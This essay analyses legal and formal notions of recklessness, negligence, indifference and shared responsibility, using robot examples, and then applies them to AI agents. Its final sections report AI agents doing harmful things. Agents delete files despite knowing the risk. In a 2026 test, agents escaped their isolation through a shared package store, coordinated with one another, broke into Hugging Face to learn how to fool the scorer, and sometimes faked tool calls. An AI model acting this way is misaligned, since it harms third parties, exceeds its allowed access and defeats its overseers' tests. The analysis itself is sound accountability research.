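If errors at the different stages are independent, 1 − ε is the product of the stages' success rates. Suppose a robot company searches its logs for near misses. The search finds the right entries with probability 0.95, a reviewer interprets them correctly with probability 0.9, and the cost is a quarter of τ. The score is 0.95 × 0.9 / 1.25 = 0.684.

A validation certificate replaces each measured error rate with a cautious upper bound. With one standard method, a measured error rate of 2% in 1,000 tests gives an upper bound of about 5.9% at 95% confidence. The same rate in 100 tests gives a bound of about 14.2%. A company that has tested its system very little therefore gets a low certified score even if the few tests went well.

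In Perrier's account, a company is reckless if it relies on a pipeline whose certified score is far below a set threshold. For example, a company is reckless if it tests a vision model only in sunny weather, finds a high error rate in simulated winter conditions, and then uses it in snow. A company that deploys a high-stakes system without any certification can also count as reckless. A company is negligent if it has a low "epistemic capacity index", the weighted share of legally important facts that it has an adequate pipeline to establish.

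The snow example fits the legal definition of recklessness well because the company has evidence of the danger and ignores it. When a certificate is missing, the fault is instead negligence if nobody at the company realized that the system needed testing, or what Perrier and the courts call wilful blindness if someone skipped testing to avoid learning the result.

The score is a poor measure of danger. A pipeline that never makes an error but has a cost of τ scores 0.5, the same as one that has no cost and is wrong half the time. Perrier says an unacceptably long running time can make the score low enough for recklessness. By that standard, a company could be reckless for making a safety check that is slow but perfectly reliable. The score also leaves out how likely an error is to hurt anyone and how serious the harm would be.

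Negligence concerns a particular risk that an agent should have noticed, but the index for negligence is an average, which can hide that risk. A company that can establish 19 out of 20 equally important facts has an index of 0.95, even if the missing fact is whether its robots can detect people in wheelchairs. Perrier's definition of constructive knowledge is more useful here. A company has constructive knowledge of a fact if it had a good enough pipeline for establishing it, whether or not it ran that pipeline. A company that didn't run its pipeline is like the robot that ignored the shadow on the floor, because both could have found out about the danger and did not.

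### The missing justification

The table shows how far each proposal represents the legal conditions for recklessness.

| Proposal | Awareness of the risk | Size of the risk | Lack of justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broersen's reckless obligation | Treats every ignorant agent as aware of its ignorance | No | No |
| Gladyshev and colleagues, exceeding a threshold | Requires only a known way to meet the threshold | Yes, by a fixed number | No |
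| Gladyshev and colleagues, not minimizing the risk | Requires only a known safer option | Only compared with other options | No |
| Gladyshev and colleagues, raising the risk | Requires only a known way not to raise it | Only compared with the previous step | No |
| Hiller and colleagues' negligence measure | Assumes it | Yes, above the unavoidable minimum | Only if no option was safer |
| Perrier's corporate recklessness | Yes, if the company has seen the certificate | No, it measures errors and cost | No |

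None of these proposals requires the harm to occur, so they fit offences of endangerment better than offences of causing injury. They also leave out the values of the harm and the precaution, so they cannot determine whether a risk was unjustifiable or how far the agent's conduct fell below the standard.

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) gives a logic that includes probabilities and utilities, although it does not define recklessness. In this logic, an agent ought to see to an outcome if every act with the highest expected utility, by the agent's own beliefs, would bring it about. At the corner, looking has a lower expected loss than rushing, so the robot ought to see to it that nobody gets hurt. If the robot put the risk at 0.005, rushing would have the lower expected loss, and the robot would have no such obligation.

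In this logic, each agent has its own probabilities, but the utility of a history is the same for all agents. This matches the law, where recklessness depends on the agent's beliefs but not on its values.

In Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's main example, a patient's chart wrongly implies that he has not eaten for at least eight hours, when he had a full meal an hour before he arrived. An anesthesiologist trusts the chart and gives the anesthetic, and the patient dies. She breached the reckless obligation under Broersen's earlier formula, since she did not know that the anesthetic was safe. Under the later logic, she did what she ought to have done given her beliefs.

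These ideas suggest a better definition. An agent is reckless about φ if:

- by its own estimate, its act might result in φ;
- by that estimate and the standard values, some other act had a higher expected utility;
- an act with the highest expected utility would have made φ less likely.

The robot that rushes with an estimate of 0.1 meets all three conditions. A robot that is certain the corner is empty does not meet the first, and a surgeon who chooses the operation with the best prospects does not meet the second. Requiring the difference in expected utility to exceed a margin would exclude minor misjudgments, such as rushing when the risk is 0.012.

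The definition still has to exclude estimates that the agent stored but did not use. A robot that became certain through carelessness does not count as reckless under this definition, but its fault was negligence.

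## How the notions relate

An agent's recklessness depends on what it believed and on values that someone else sets, whereas its indifference depends on its own values. The six robots at the corner illustrate how recklessness and indifference relate to each other, and to intention and negligence. The actual risk of injury from rushing is 0.1, and w is the weight a robot gives to an injury.

- **Full-weight:** It has w = 1 and looks first.
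- **Low-weight:** It has w = 0.05, knows the risk and rushes to save time.
- **Zero-weight:** It has w = 0, knows the risk and rushes to save time.
- **Unaware:** It rushes, certain that nobody is there, because it never checked for people, although it could have.
- **Attacking:** It knows the risk and rushes in order to injure someone.
- **Shortcut:** It has w = 0 and looks first, but only because looking happens to be quicker today.

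In the table, "indifferent" means that w = 0, and "responsible" means counterfactually responsible for an injury.

| Robot | Intends an injury | Reckless | Negligent | Indifferent | Responsible, if someone is there | Responsible, if nobody is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-weight | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Low-weight | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Zero-weight | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
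| Unaware | No | Disputed | Yes | Depends on its weight | Yes | No |
| Attacking | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shortcut | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Only responsibility depends on whether anyone is there. The other verdicts concern the robot's choice, which is the same either way. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan conclude in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that results also should not affect punishment. Simons explains in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* (2010) that they would give a driver who speeds round a blind curve the same punishment whether he kills the people in an oncoming car, just misses them or finds the lane empty.

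### What implies what

The low-weight robot is reckless but not indifferent, since it would have looked if the risk had been above 0.2. The shortcut robot is indifferent because it would risk injuring someone to save any amount of time, but it is not reckless because rushing today would save none.

If someone is there, the full-weight and shortcut robots both see to it that nobody gets hurt, but only the full-weight robot intends this. If nobody could get hurt, the full-weight robot would have had no reason to look, whereas the shortcut robot would have looked anyway.

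A robot can be reckless even if it gives injuries full weight, so recklessness does not imply indifference even in the looser sense of giving injuries too little weight, which might describe the low-weight robot. Suppose a robot correctly counts an injury as a loss of 100 but counts one unit of lost time as a loss of 20. Rushing then has an expected loss of 10 and looking has a loss of 20, so the robot rushes. It is reckless because it overvalues time. If a robot minimizes its expected loss by its own values, its recklessness implies only that it undervalues injuries relative to what it gains by rushing.

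Intention does not imply recklessness either. Simons discusses a textbook case in which someone gives a hated aunt a plane ticket, hoping the plane will crash and kill her, and it does. The giver has no reason to think this plane less safe than any other, and the aunt might be glad to accept the ticket, so the risk is reasonable to impose. The *Model Penal Code* avoids the question by treating proof of purpose as enough wherever an offense requires recklessness.

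An agent can also be indifferent to an injury and intend it, if the injury is a means to something else. For example, a robot with w = 0 might knock someone down to clear a path.

### The robot that never checked

On the standard view, the unaware robot is negligent and not reckless, whatever its weight. Duff would call it reckless if it failed to check because it did not care.

Duff's test has trouble with failures that have two sufficient explanations. Suppose the robot has w = 0, so it would not have bothered to check, and also has a timing fault that would have prevented the check anyway. Duff asks whether anything other than indifference could explain the failure. The fault could, so the robot does not count as reckless, even though it would not have checked with working timing. It would be better to ask whether the robot would have checked without the fault.

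Alexander and Ferzan disagree with both views, because they think nobody is culpable for a risk they did not notice. In their example, Sam and Ruth leave their small child in a bath with the water running while they go downstairs to greet dinner guests. They know they must go back, and correctly believe they have plenty of time, but they become so absorbed in impressing the guests that they forget, with tragic consequences. Alexander and Ferzan argue that Sam and Ruth did not think they were taking a substantial risk when they went downstairs, and that once they had forgotten the child, they could not make themselves remember. They conclude that it would be unjust to punish Sam and Ruth for something they could not control.

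Simons thinks most people will see this case as a counterexample to the view it is meant to support. He compares an unaware agent with a reasonable person who has the same beliefs and also has the attention, self-control and ability to draw inferences that a community can fairly expect. A driver who looks away from the road to change a CD may not be thinking about danger, but he knows that he is driving and could easily pay attention.

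Simons has the better argument, since people can have an ability without using it. The unaware robot could have run a check, and it had the information that it was approaching a blind corner. If its program had no way to start the check at that point, the control argument would succeed for the robot, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote the program.

### One scale or two

The *Model Penal Code* ranks its mental states in one order: purpose, knowledge, recklessness, negligence. The distinction between knowing that harm will result and having the purpose of causing it appears to be an American invention. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) traces it to a legal treatise from the 1830s.

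Knowledge, recklessness and negligence differ from one another in what the agent believed, and purpose differs from all three in what the agent wanted. In *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, Simons (2014) objects that the order overemphasizes belief, and argues that an agent's concern for others is a separate dimension of its culpability. The low-weight and zero-weight robots have the same beliefs but differ in concern, while an unaware robot with w = 0 has the same concern as the zero-weight robot but different beliefs.

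Critics reply that grading people by their concern punishes them for their character rather than for what they did. The shortcut robot illustrates this objection, because it has the same weight as the zero-weight robot but has done nothing wrong. Simons agrees that a bad attitude is not enough, and requires the agent's choices and actions to show it.

*Too Objective for Culpability* (Sarch 2023) similarly ties culpability to the disregard that an act shows, not to all the disregard that led the agent to act. Rushing at a known risk of 0.1 to save one unit of time shows only that w is below 0.1. By that standard, the low-weight and zero-weight robots are equally culpable for rushing, even though the zero-weight robot cares less.

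*Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing* argues that the Code's order can even rank the less culpable person as more culpable. It compares a woman who deliberately kills an abusive partner because she sees no other escape with a police officer such as Derek Chauvin. Chauvin killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck while arresting him, and a jury convicted him of unintentional murder and manslaughter.

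The usual defense of the order is that purposeful agents are committed to the harm. If someone pushes a bystander in front of a trolley to stop it and the bystander escapes, the pusher has to drag them back. A reckless agent can be relieved when the person they endangered escapes. But the article points out that a reluctant purposeful agent would take a less harmful alternative even if it required a sacrifice, whereas a callous reckless agent ignores easy alternatives. It calls this willingness to take an alternative an "avoidance commitment".

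At the corner, one can measure such a commitment by how much time a robot would give up to avoid a given risk. For a risk of 0.1, the full-weight robot would give up at most 10 units of time, the low-weight robot at most 0.5, and the zero-weight robot none. This measures concern more directly than the Code's labels do. However, it does not help with the attacking robot, which wants the injury for its own sake and so has no use for another means. The argument therefore shows that purpose is not always worse than recklessness, but not that purpose is irrelevant.

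### Reducing everything to recklessness

Alexander and Ferzan try to restore a single standard by replacing all the Code's mental states with recklessness. In their version, recklessness depends only on how likely the agent believed the harm to be and on the agent's reasons for taking the risk. The whole criminal law would become one rule against taking risks that one's reasons do not justify. Knowledge is then the extreme case of believing harm likely, and purpose is usually an extreme case of a bad reason. If an act endangers several interests, such as life and property, they add up the risks.

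The table compares this proposal with the Code's order and with a scale based only on how much weight an agent gives to injuries. The knowing robot rushes to save time although it knows someone is there.

| Which robot is more culpable? | The Code's order | Alexander and Ferzan | Concern alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-weight or zero-weight | Equal | Equal | Zero-weight |
| Zero-weight or unaware with w = 0 | Zero-weight | Zero-weight | Equal |
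| Attacking or knowing | Attacking | Depends on how much worse the reason is | Attacking |
| Full-weight or shortcut | Neither is culpable | Neither is culpable | Shortcut |

Simons calls the idea powerful and elegant but doubts that two variables are enough. In one example, Kim and Larry both want to kill someone. Larry fires at point-blank range, with a 99% chance of success, while Kim fires from across the room for excitement, with a 30% chance. Simons doubts that Kim is much less culpable than Larry. Alexander and Ferzan could reply that a murderous reason counts so heavily that the difference in risk hardly matters. But that reply requires a rule for when a reason is bad enough, and the two variables don't provide one.

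Simons also uses an example from Leo Katz about a driver speeding to the hospital with very sick passengers. Knowingly killing one pedestrian to save five passengers seems much worse than taking a 20% risk of killing one pedestrian to save one passenger, even though both choices save five lives per expected death. Simons infers that knowledge differs from recklessness in kind, not just in degree.

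Alexander and Ferzan can accept part of this. They suggest that building a tunnel might be justified even if it will kill several unidentified people, but not if the drilling is sure to kill one particular neighbor. But then culpability depends on how an act spreads risks among people, as well as on the size of the risks and the reasons for taking them.

Alexander and Ferzan's standard also sets no minimum level of risk, so someone who walks through a crowd solely in the hope that a person will bump into him and get hurt would count as a criminal, however unlikely an injury is. They do propose that legislatures assign weights to different interests and reasons, but Simons expects those weights to become about as complicated as the codes they were meant to replace.

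A reckless act, in their terms, shows "insufficient concern" for others. The phrase is a verdict on the act, so it can apply even to an agent who is not indifferent. Suppose Darla is very fond of Abe, but plays Russian roulette with him and kills him. Her act shows insufficient concern because she had no adequate reason for the risk, even if his death devastates her.

Alexander and Ferzan therefore offer a single test of whether an act was culpable, but they do not reduce all the notions to a single quantity. Belief and concern remain separate, and even together they do not determine recklessness. The zero-weight and shortcut robots have the same belief about the risk of rushing and give injuries the same weight, but they differ in what they had to gain by rushing, so they acted differently.

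### Whether people tell the mental states apart

Shen and colleagues tested whether ordinary people recognize the Code's categories and assign punishment in the Code's order. They wrote 30 short stories about a man named John who causes some harm, such as leaving planks on a trail where cyclists then crash. Each story had five versions that differed only in the sentence describing John's state of mind, making 150 scenarios. In earlier studies, people saw several versions of the same story, which made the differences obvious. In these experiments, each of the 1,326 participants saw only one version of each story.

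In one experiment, 201 people read the legal definitions and chose the one that fitted John. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

| John's mental state | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% |
| Knowing | 50% |
| Reckless | 40% |
| Negligent | 48% |
| Blameless | 88% |

In another experiment, 196 people rated from 0 to 9 how much John deserved punishment, without seeing the definitions. They rated purposeful harm highest, negligent harm much lower and blameless harm lowest, as the Code assumes. But ratings for knowing and reckless harm differed significantly in only 6 of the 30 stories, and in one of those 6, people rated the reckless version higher. Showing people the definitions or letting them practice sorting the scenarios first did not solve the problem.

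The wording may explain part of this result. In some of the recklessness phrases, John knew that harm was very likely, which is close to knowledge. In another, he didn't care, while the knowledge phrases didn't describe his attitude. Some reckless versions thus combined a lower risk with an obvious lack of concern, and people who care about both might well punish them as much as the knowing versions. Nine law professors sorted the scenarios with 84% accuracy, so the wording was clear enough for experts, but it still confounded belief with concern.

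A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *The Language of Mens Rea* (Jones, Ginther and colleagues, 2014), supports this caution. It found that even small changes in phrasing can significantly alter how people judge a defendant. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, 2018) examined beliefs about facts, such as whether a briefcase contains drugs, rather than beliefs about results, and found that people applied the categories largely as the Code assumes. The difficulty therefore seems to depend on the wording and the kind of case, and does not show that people cannot grasp the distinction.

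Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, asked whether knowledge and recklessness are different states in the brain. They scanned 40 people who were deciding whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint. Participants saw between one and five suitcases, only one of which held the hidden contents, and would carry one picked at random. They therefore knew they would be carrying the contents if there was one suitcase, and had a 0.2 chance of carrying them if there were five. The researchers also varied the chance of a search, which they showed to half the participants before the suitcases and to the other half afterward.

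When participants saw the search risk first, a statistical model that used only the brain scans distinguished one suitcase from five with 71% accuracy. Its accuracy was 80% for one suitcase against three, but only 55% for one against two, which was not significantly better than chance. When participants saw the suitcases first, the model did no better than chance at any level of risk.

Vilares and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, call for larger studies by independent laboratories, and warn against changing legal practice because of a single study. The experiment supports a difference between certainty and uncertainty more than one between legal knowledge and recklessness. The instructions described the contents as valuable items, such as documents or microchip processors, and left out the word "contraband" to avoid putting off law-abiding participants. They therefore gave participants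 no indication that the risk was unjustifiable. The experiment also varied only what participants believed, not how much they cared about harming anyone, so it cannot show whether indifference is a separate state.

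## Applying the definitions to AI agents

An AI agent can use a definition of responsibility to guide its choices, and people can use one to judge what the agent did. A definition may suit one purpose but not the other. For example, suppose a definition counts everyone who could have prevented an accident as responsible for it. A court can use this definition to identify those parties and then decide which of them should have acted. But an agent that tries never to be responsible in this sense will prevent every accident it can, even if that means overruling other people.

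### Agents that interfere

Suppose a robot controls the gate to a steep path. Ann knows that one ride in ten ends in a fall, and wants to cycle down anyway. If the robot leaves the gate open and she falls, it is counterfactually responsible, because it knew that locking the gate would prevent the fall. A robot that follows an instruction to avoid counterfactual responsibility will therefore lock her out.

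The same problem arises with impact measures, which penalize an agent for its side effects so that it does its task without changing much else. Researchers call an agent "clingy" if it also stops other people from having effects. One remedy is to penalize only what would not have happened if the agent had done nothing, but this lets the robot leave the gate open without penalty, because Ann would have fallen anyway.

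This remedy works for a single choice, but over several steps people respond to what the agent does. Suppose the robot moves a vase and Ann then decides to break it, which she would not have done if the robot had left it alone. The measure penalizes the robot for her decision, so the robot has a reason to stop her. At each step, a more refined measure compares two simulations that differ only in whether the robot takes its latest action. By the time Ann breaks the vase, the robot's earlier move is part of both simulations, so her decision no longer counts against the robot. This measure also ignores effects that never occur, such as the breakage a robot avoids by catching a vase it has pushed off a table.

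The refined measure has a loophole, however. If Ann's decisions never count against the robot, it can use threats or tricks to make her do things that it would be penalized for doing itself. Penalizing an agent for other people's reactions would discourage this manipulation, but it would also give the agent a reason to restrain them. One objection is that restraining people is itself a large effect, so an agent penalized for all its effects might learn to leave people alone. Whether the robot would leave Ann alone at the gate depends on how the measure weighs a lost ride against a fall.

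The same trade-off applies to definitions of responsibility. Ann falls in both of the table's cases, but in the second she rides only because the robot lied that the path was safe.

| Does the robot meet the definition? | It left the gate open | It lied about the path |
|---|---|---|
| Active responsibility | No | No |
| Counterfactual responsibility | Yes | Yes |
| Inexcusable passive responsibility | Yes | Yes |
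| Actual cause, if doing nothing is never a cause | No | Yes |
| Recklessness, if Ann's freedom has value | No | Yes |

Active responsibility never gives the robot a reason to restrain Ann, because in stit logic one agent cannot see to it that another acts. For the same reason, it does not account for the lie. Actual causation without omissions gives the right answer in both cases, but only because the gate was already open. If Ann had to ask the robot to unlock the gate, unlocking it would be a cause of her fall, so the robot would refuse. The robot would also fail to close an open gate to protect a toddler, because omissions don't count as causes.

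The definition of recklessness handles all these cases, because it compares the robot's options by standard values. Suppose a fall counts as a loss of 10 and stopping Ann from riding as a loss of 3. Leaving the gate open has an expected loss of 1, so it is not reckless. Lying to her is reckless, because she would have stayed safely at home if the robot had told her the truth. Stopping a toddler is a much smaller loss than stopping Ann, so the robot should lock the gate. But this works only if someone has decided how much people's freedom is worth and which ways of influencing them are acceptable.

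### Dividing responsibility and putting a price on it

An agent that weighs responsibility against other goals needs a measure of its own share. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* calculates each agent's share with the Shapley value, which averages what the agent adds to a group over all the orders in which the agents could join. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, these shares add up to a fixed total.

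In the paper's example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. They would have crashed only if both failed. For each group of cars, one holds fixed what its members did and assumes that any other car acts to minimize the chance of a crash.

| Cars whose failure to brake is held fixed | Probability of a crash |
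|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

Car 1 adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if it joins first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.64. By the same method, car 2's share is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk the cars could have avoided. Car 1's share is larger because its brakes were more likely to work.

This measure is clingy too. Ann has a 0.1 probability of falling if she rides and the robot leaves the gate open, and zero otherwise, so she and the robot each have a share of 0.05. The robot can reduce its share to 0 by locking the gate.

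In the paper's model, each agent then maximizes its expected reward minus λ times its share of responsibility, where λ is the weight given to responsibility. The solutions are Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. In the example, braking gives car 1 a reward of 3 and car 2 a reward of 1, while not braking gives them 2 and 3. A crash reduces their rewards by 3 and 1. With λ = 10, the paper gives an equilibrium in which car 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625.

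That result does not follow from these payoffs. Braking gives car 1 a higher reward, a lower risk and no responsibility, so car 1 always brakes. Car 2's expected payoff is then 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 if it brakes and 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 if it does not, and not braking gives it a responsibility share of 0.08. It therefore brakes only if 0.08λ > 1.92, or λ > 24. At λ = 10, the responsibility penalty is only 0.8, which is too low to stop car 2 from taking the risk.

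Calculating the shares takes only polynomial memory, and so does finding an equilibrium when the outcome is that something eventually happens or never happens. The time may still be exponential, because the formula for one agent's share covers every group of the other agents. With 20 agents, there are 524,288 such groups.

### What a language model knows

Judging whether an agent was reckless requires knowing what risk it was aware of. The robot at the corner has an estimate of 0.1. A language model may have no such number, and it may describe a danger correctly when asked, then ignore it while carrying out a task.

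Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*. They collected 328 records of agents taking risky actions in a simulated environment, such as deleting files to free up disk space without checking whether they were important. They turned each record into three tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether an action is risky, given a general description | Over 98% |
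| Identification | Say whether the actions in the detailed record are risky | 60.3% to 88.4% |
| Execution | Continue the task from just before the risky action, without taking any risk | 4.8% to 25.6% |

The tested models, which included GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2023 to 2025, so the figures do not describe current models. The gap between identification and execution was not clearly smaller in the more capable models.

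Two features of the design probably exaggerate the gap. All 328 cases were risky, so a model that called everything risky would pass the first two tests. An agent had also gone wrong in every case before the test, so the execution scores do not measure how often agents take risks in ordinary work.

In Duff's terms, the first test measures only stored knowledge, not knowledge that guides action. A model that passes the test and then deletes the files may have failed to recall the risk, which would make it negligent at most. Or it may have noticed the risk and gone ahead, which would be reckless if the risk was unjustified. If it went ahead because it gave no weight to losing the files, it was also indifferent.

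To help tell these explanations apart, one could remind the agent just before it acts that the files may be the only copies, without telling it to be careful. The agent would stop if it had merely failed to recall the risk, but would carry on if it were indifferent.

Tang and colleagues similarly added safety guidelines to the prompt, which raised DeepSeek-R1's execution score from 15.6% to 69.2% but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 4.9% to 16.5%. The improvement could come from the guidelines' reminder of risks or from their instruction to avoid them. In another experiment, the same model reviewed each action before the agent took it, using a general description of the situation, and sent back objections. Scores rose to between 45.4% and 79.6%. This suggests that much of the problem was a failure of recall, since the models identified many of the risks when prompted to look for them.

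There is evidence that a model was aware of a risk when it acted if its written reasoning mentions the risk beforehand, or if its choice changes when only the risk changes. Varying the risk cannot identify a model that knows the risk and does not care, because that model makes the same choice either way. For such a model, the written reasoning is usually the best evidence available, though the model can omit things from it.

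An agent may also take a known risk because of its attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but most people would not treat them alike. The paper discusses whether an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk or have one that its developers set or limit. Copying the user seems fine when the agent is choosing the user's restaurant. But at a blind corner the robot puts someone else at risk, so the user's tolerance for risk would not make the robot less reckless.

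### Judging agents by their logs

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that works out responsibility from the messages agents send one another. Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it acts on and states the effect it is trying to achieve. The system seals the record so that any later change is detectable.

After an accident, Audita first discards commands whose effects didn't contribute to the harm, just as Billy's rock didn't contribute because it never hit the bottle. It applies the latest Halpern–Pearl definition to the remaining commands and gives each agent a degree of responsibility. It then reruns the incident without each supposed cause to check that the risk of harm falls. Its report has the same four parts as a negligence claim, so if a rule required the robot to look and the robot instead rushed into someone, Audita would report a duty, a breach,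 a causal degree of 1 and an injury.

An agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and was a cause of the harm. Failing to act counts only if a duty required the act, so a robot with no duty to lock the gate is not culpable for Ann's fall. Duties are thus another way to avoid clinginess, provided someone has written the right ones.

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school math problems, with some faults introduced deliberately. They measured how far each method's results were from the correct degrees of responsibility. The error was 0.589 for a language model asked to name the culprit, 0.223 for the Shapley value and 0.159 for the version of Audita that does not need the right answers to the problems. When they removed duties, Audita's error rose to 0.408.

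Audita made no errors on simulated robot accidents whose structures were drawn from 42 public accident records. In 300 cases where nobody was at fault, it blamed nobody, whereas language models always blamed someone, even though they could answer "none".

These scores partly reflect that Du and Chen defined the correct answers with the same kind of degrees and duties that Audita uses. The results show that the system applies its definition accurately, but not that the definition is right. Changing only the standard of duty reversed the finding on culpability in 69.8% of cases, so the choice of rules matters at least as much as the analysis of causes.

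Du and Chen prove that Audita never finds an agent culpable if the agent's own recorded conduct followed the rules. For example, an attacker could program itself to do harm whenever an innocent robot sends a certain message, which would make the message a cause of the harm. Audita would report the robot's involvement but not find it culpable. Du and Chen also prove that if agents can make honest mistakes, no standard based only on recorded conduct can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

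Audita's guarantees assume that investigators can rerun the agents exactly, that nobody steals a signing key, and that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. Audita also does not represent what an agent believed, so it cannot distinguish recklessness from negligence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Some agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked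 so that they could fool it.

In November, California sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. It also reports that Hugging Face found intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

Let φ be "someone broke into Hugging Face's systems". The table shows the main facts that the definitions require.

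| Question | The agents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did its choice guarantee φ? | Unclear, though METR identified agents that took key steps | No, since running the test did not make a break-in certain |
| Could it have prevented φ? | Together, yes; one agent alone, probably not | Yes, by not running the test |
| Did it cause φ, and to what degree? | The attackers did, but their individual degrees are unknown | Yes, since there would have been no attack without the test |
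| What risk was it aware of? | Partly known from their reasoning | Disputed |
| What did it intend? | To learn about the scorer, with the break-in as a means | No sign that it intended a break-in |
| How much weight did it give the harm? | Unknown | Unknown |

With 700 attackers, the blameworthiness of any one may be close to 0, because the others would probably have succeeded without it. But many of the attackers were copies of the same model. If we treat the model as a single agent that chooses a policy for all its copies, a policy of refusing could have prevented much or all of the attack. Blameworthiness therefore depends on whether "the agent" means a single run or the model.

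The agents' awareness is clearer than in the 2025 tests. METR found that they realized the attack was unethical and outside their task, so joining it was not a failure of recall. At least one agent refused to take part. Those that joined did so because they thought research into cheating would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Whether joining was reckless also depends on how much harm they expected, but it is hard to see what could have justified the risk.

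The evidence for this comes from the agents' written reasoning. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, but the agents did not seem to be trying to manipulate their reasoning, which makes it more credible. However, METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A system like Audita might have missed the coordination, since the agents communicated through a channel not meant for messages.

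It is harder to say whether the agents were indifferent. To find out, one would have to vary the harm and see when they stopped. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

For OpenAI, the main question is what its staff knew before the test. The state's complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Staff could know that a model is dangerous without knowing that it may escape from a particular test, but earlier incidents could have warned them of that risk. According to OpenAI's account, which METR cites, agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May, and a model gained administrator access to the package store on June 26. If staff knew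 about these events and ran the test without better isolation, that would be good evidence of recklessness. If they should have noticed the events but did not, that would suggest negligence. Xinhua also reports the state's claim that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but only those that staff knew about before the attack bear on this question.

Recklessness also requires that the risk was unjustified. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes what appears to be the same incident and says that the testers had disabled safety classifiers to measure the agent's raw capability. That purpose is legitimate, but disabling the classifiers made isolation more important. OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. Such precautions were probably possible in July, but judging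 whether omitting them was unreasonable requires knowing how burdensome they would have been.

Hilbert argues that responsibility for an AI system's output should be traced to the human decisions behind it, from the choice of a training objective to monitoring after release. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes a similar view, rejecting the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

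Whether blaming the agents would excuse OpenAI depends on the measure of responsibility. Under counterfactual responsibility, or Chockler and Halpern's degrees, OpenAI can be fully responsible no matter how many agents are also responsible. Under the Shapley value, any share assigned to the agents reduces OpenAI's share. Since the agents cannot pay compensation, a court that used Shapley shares to set damages should add the agents' shares to that of the company that ran them.
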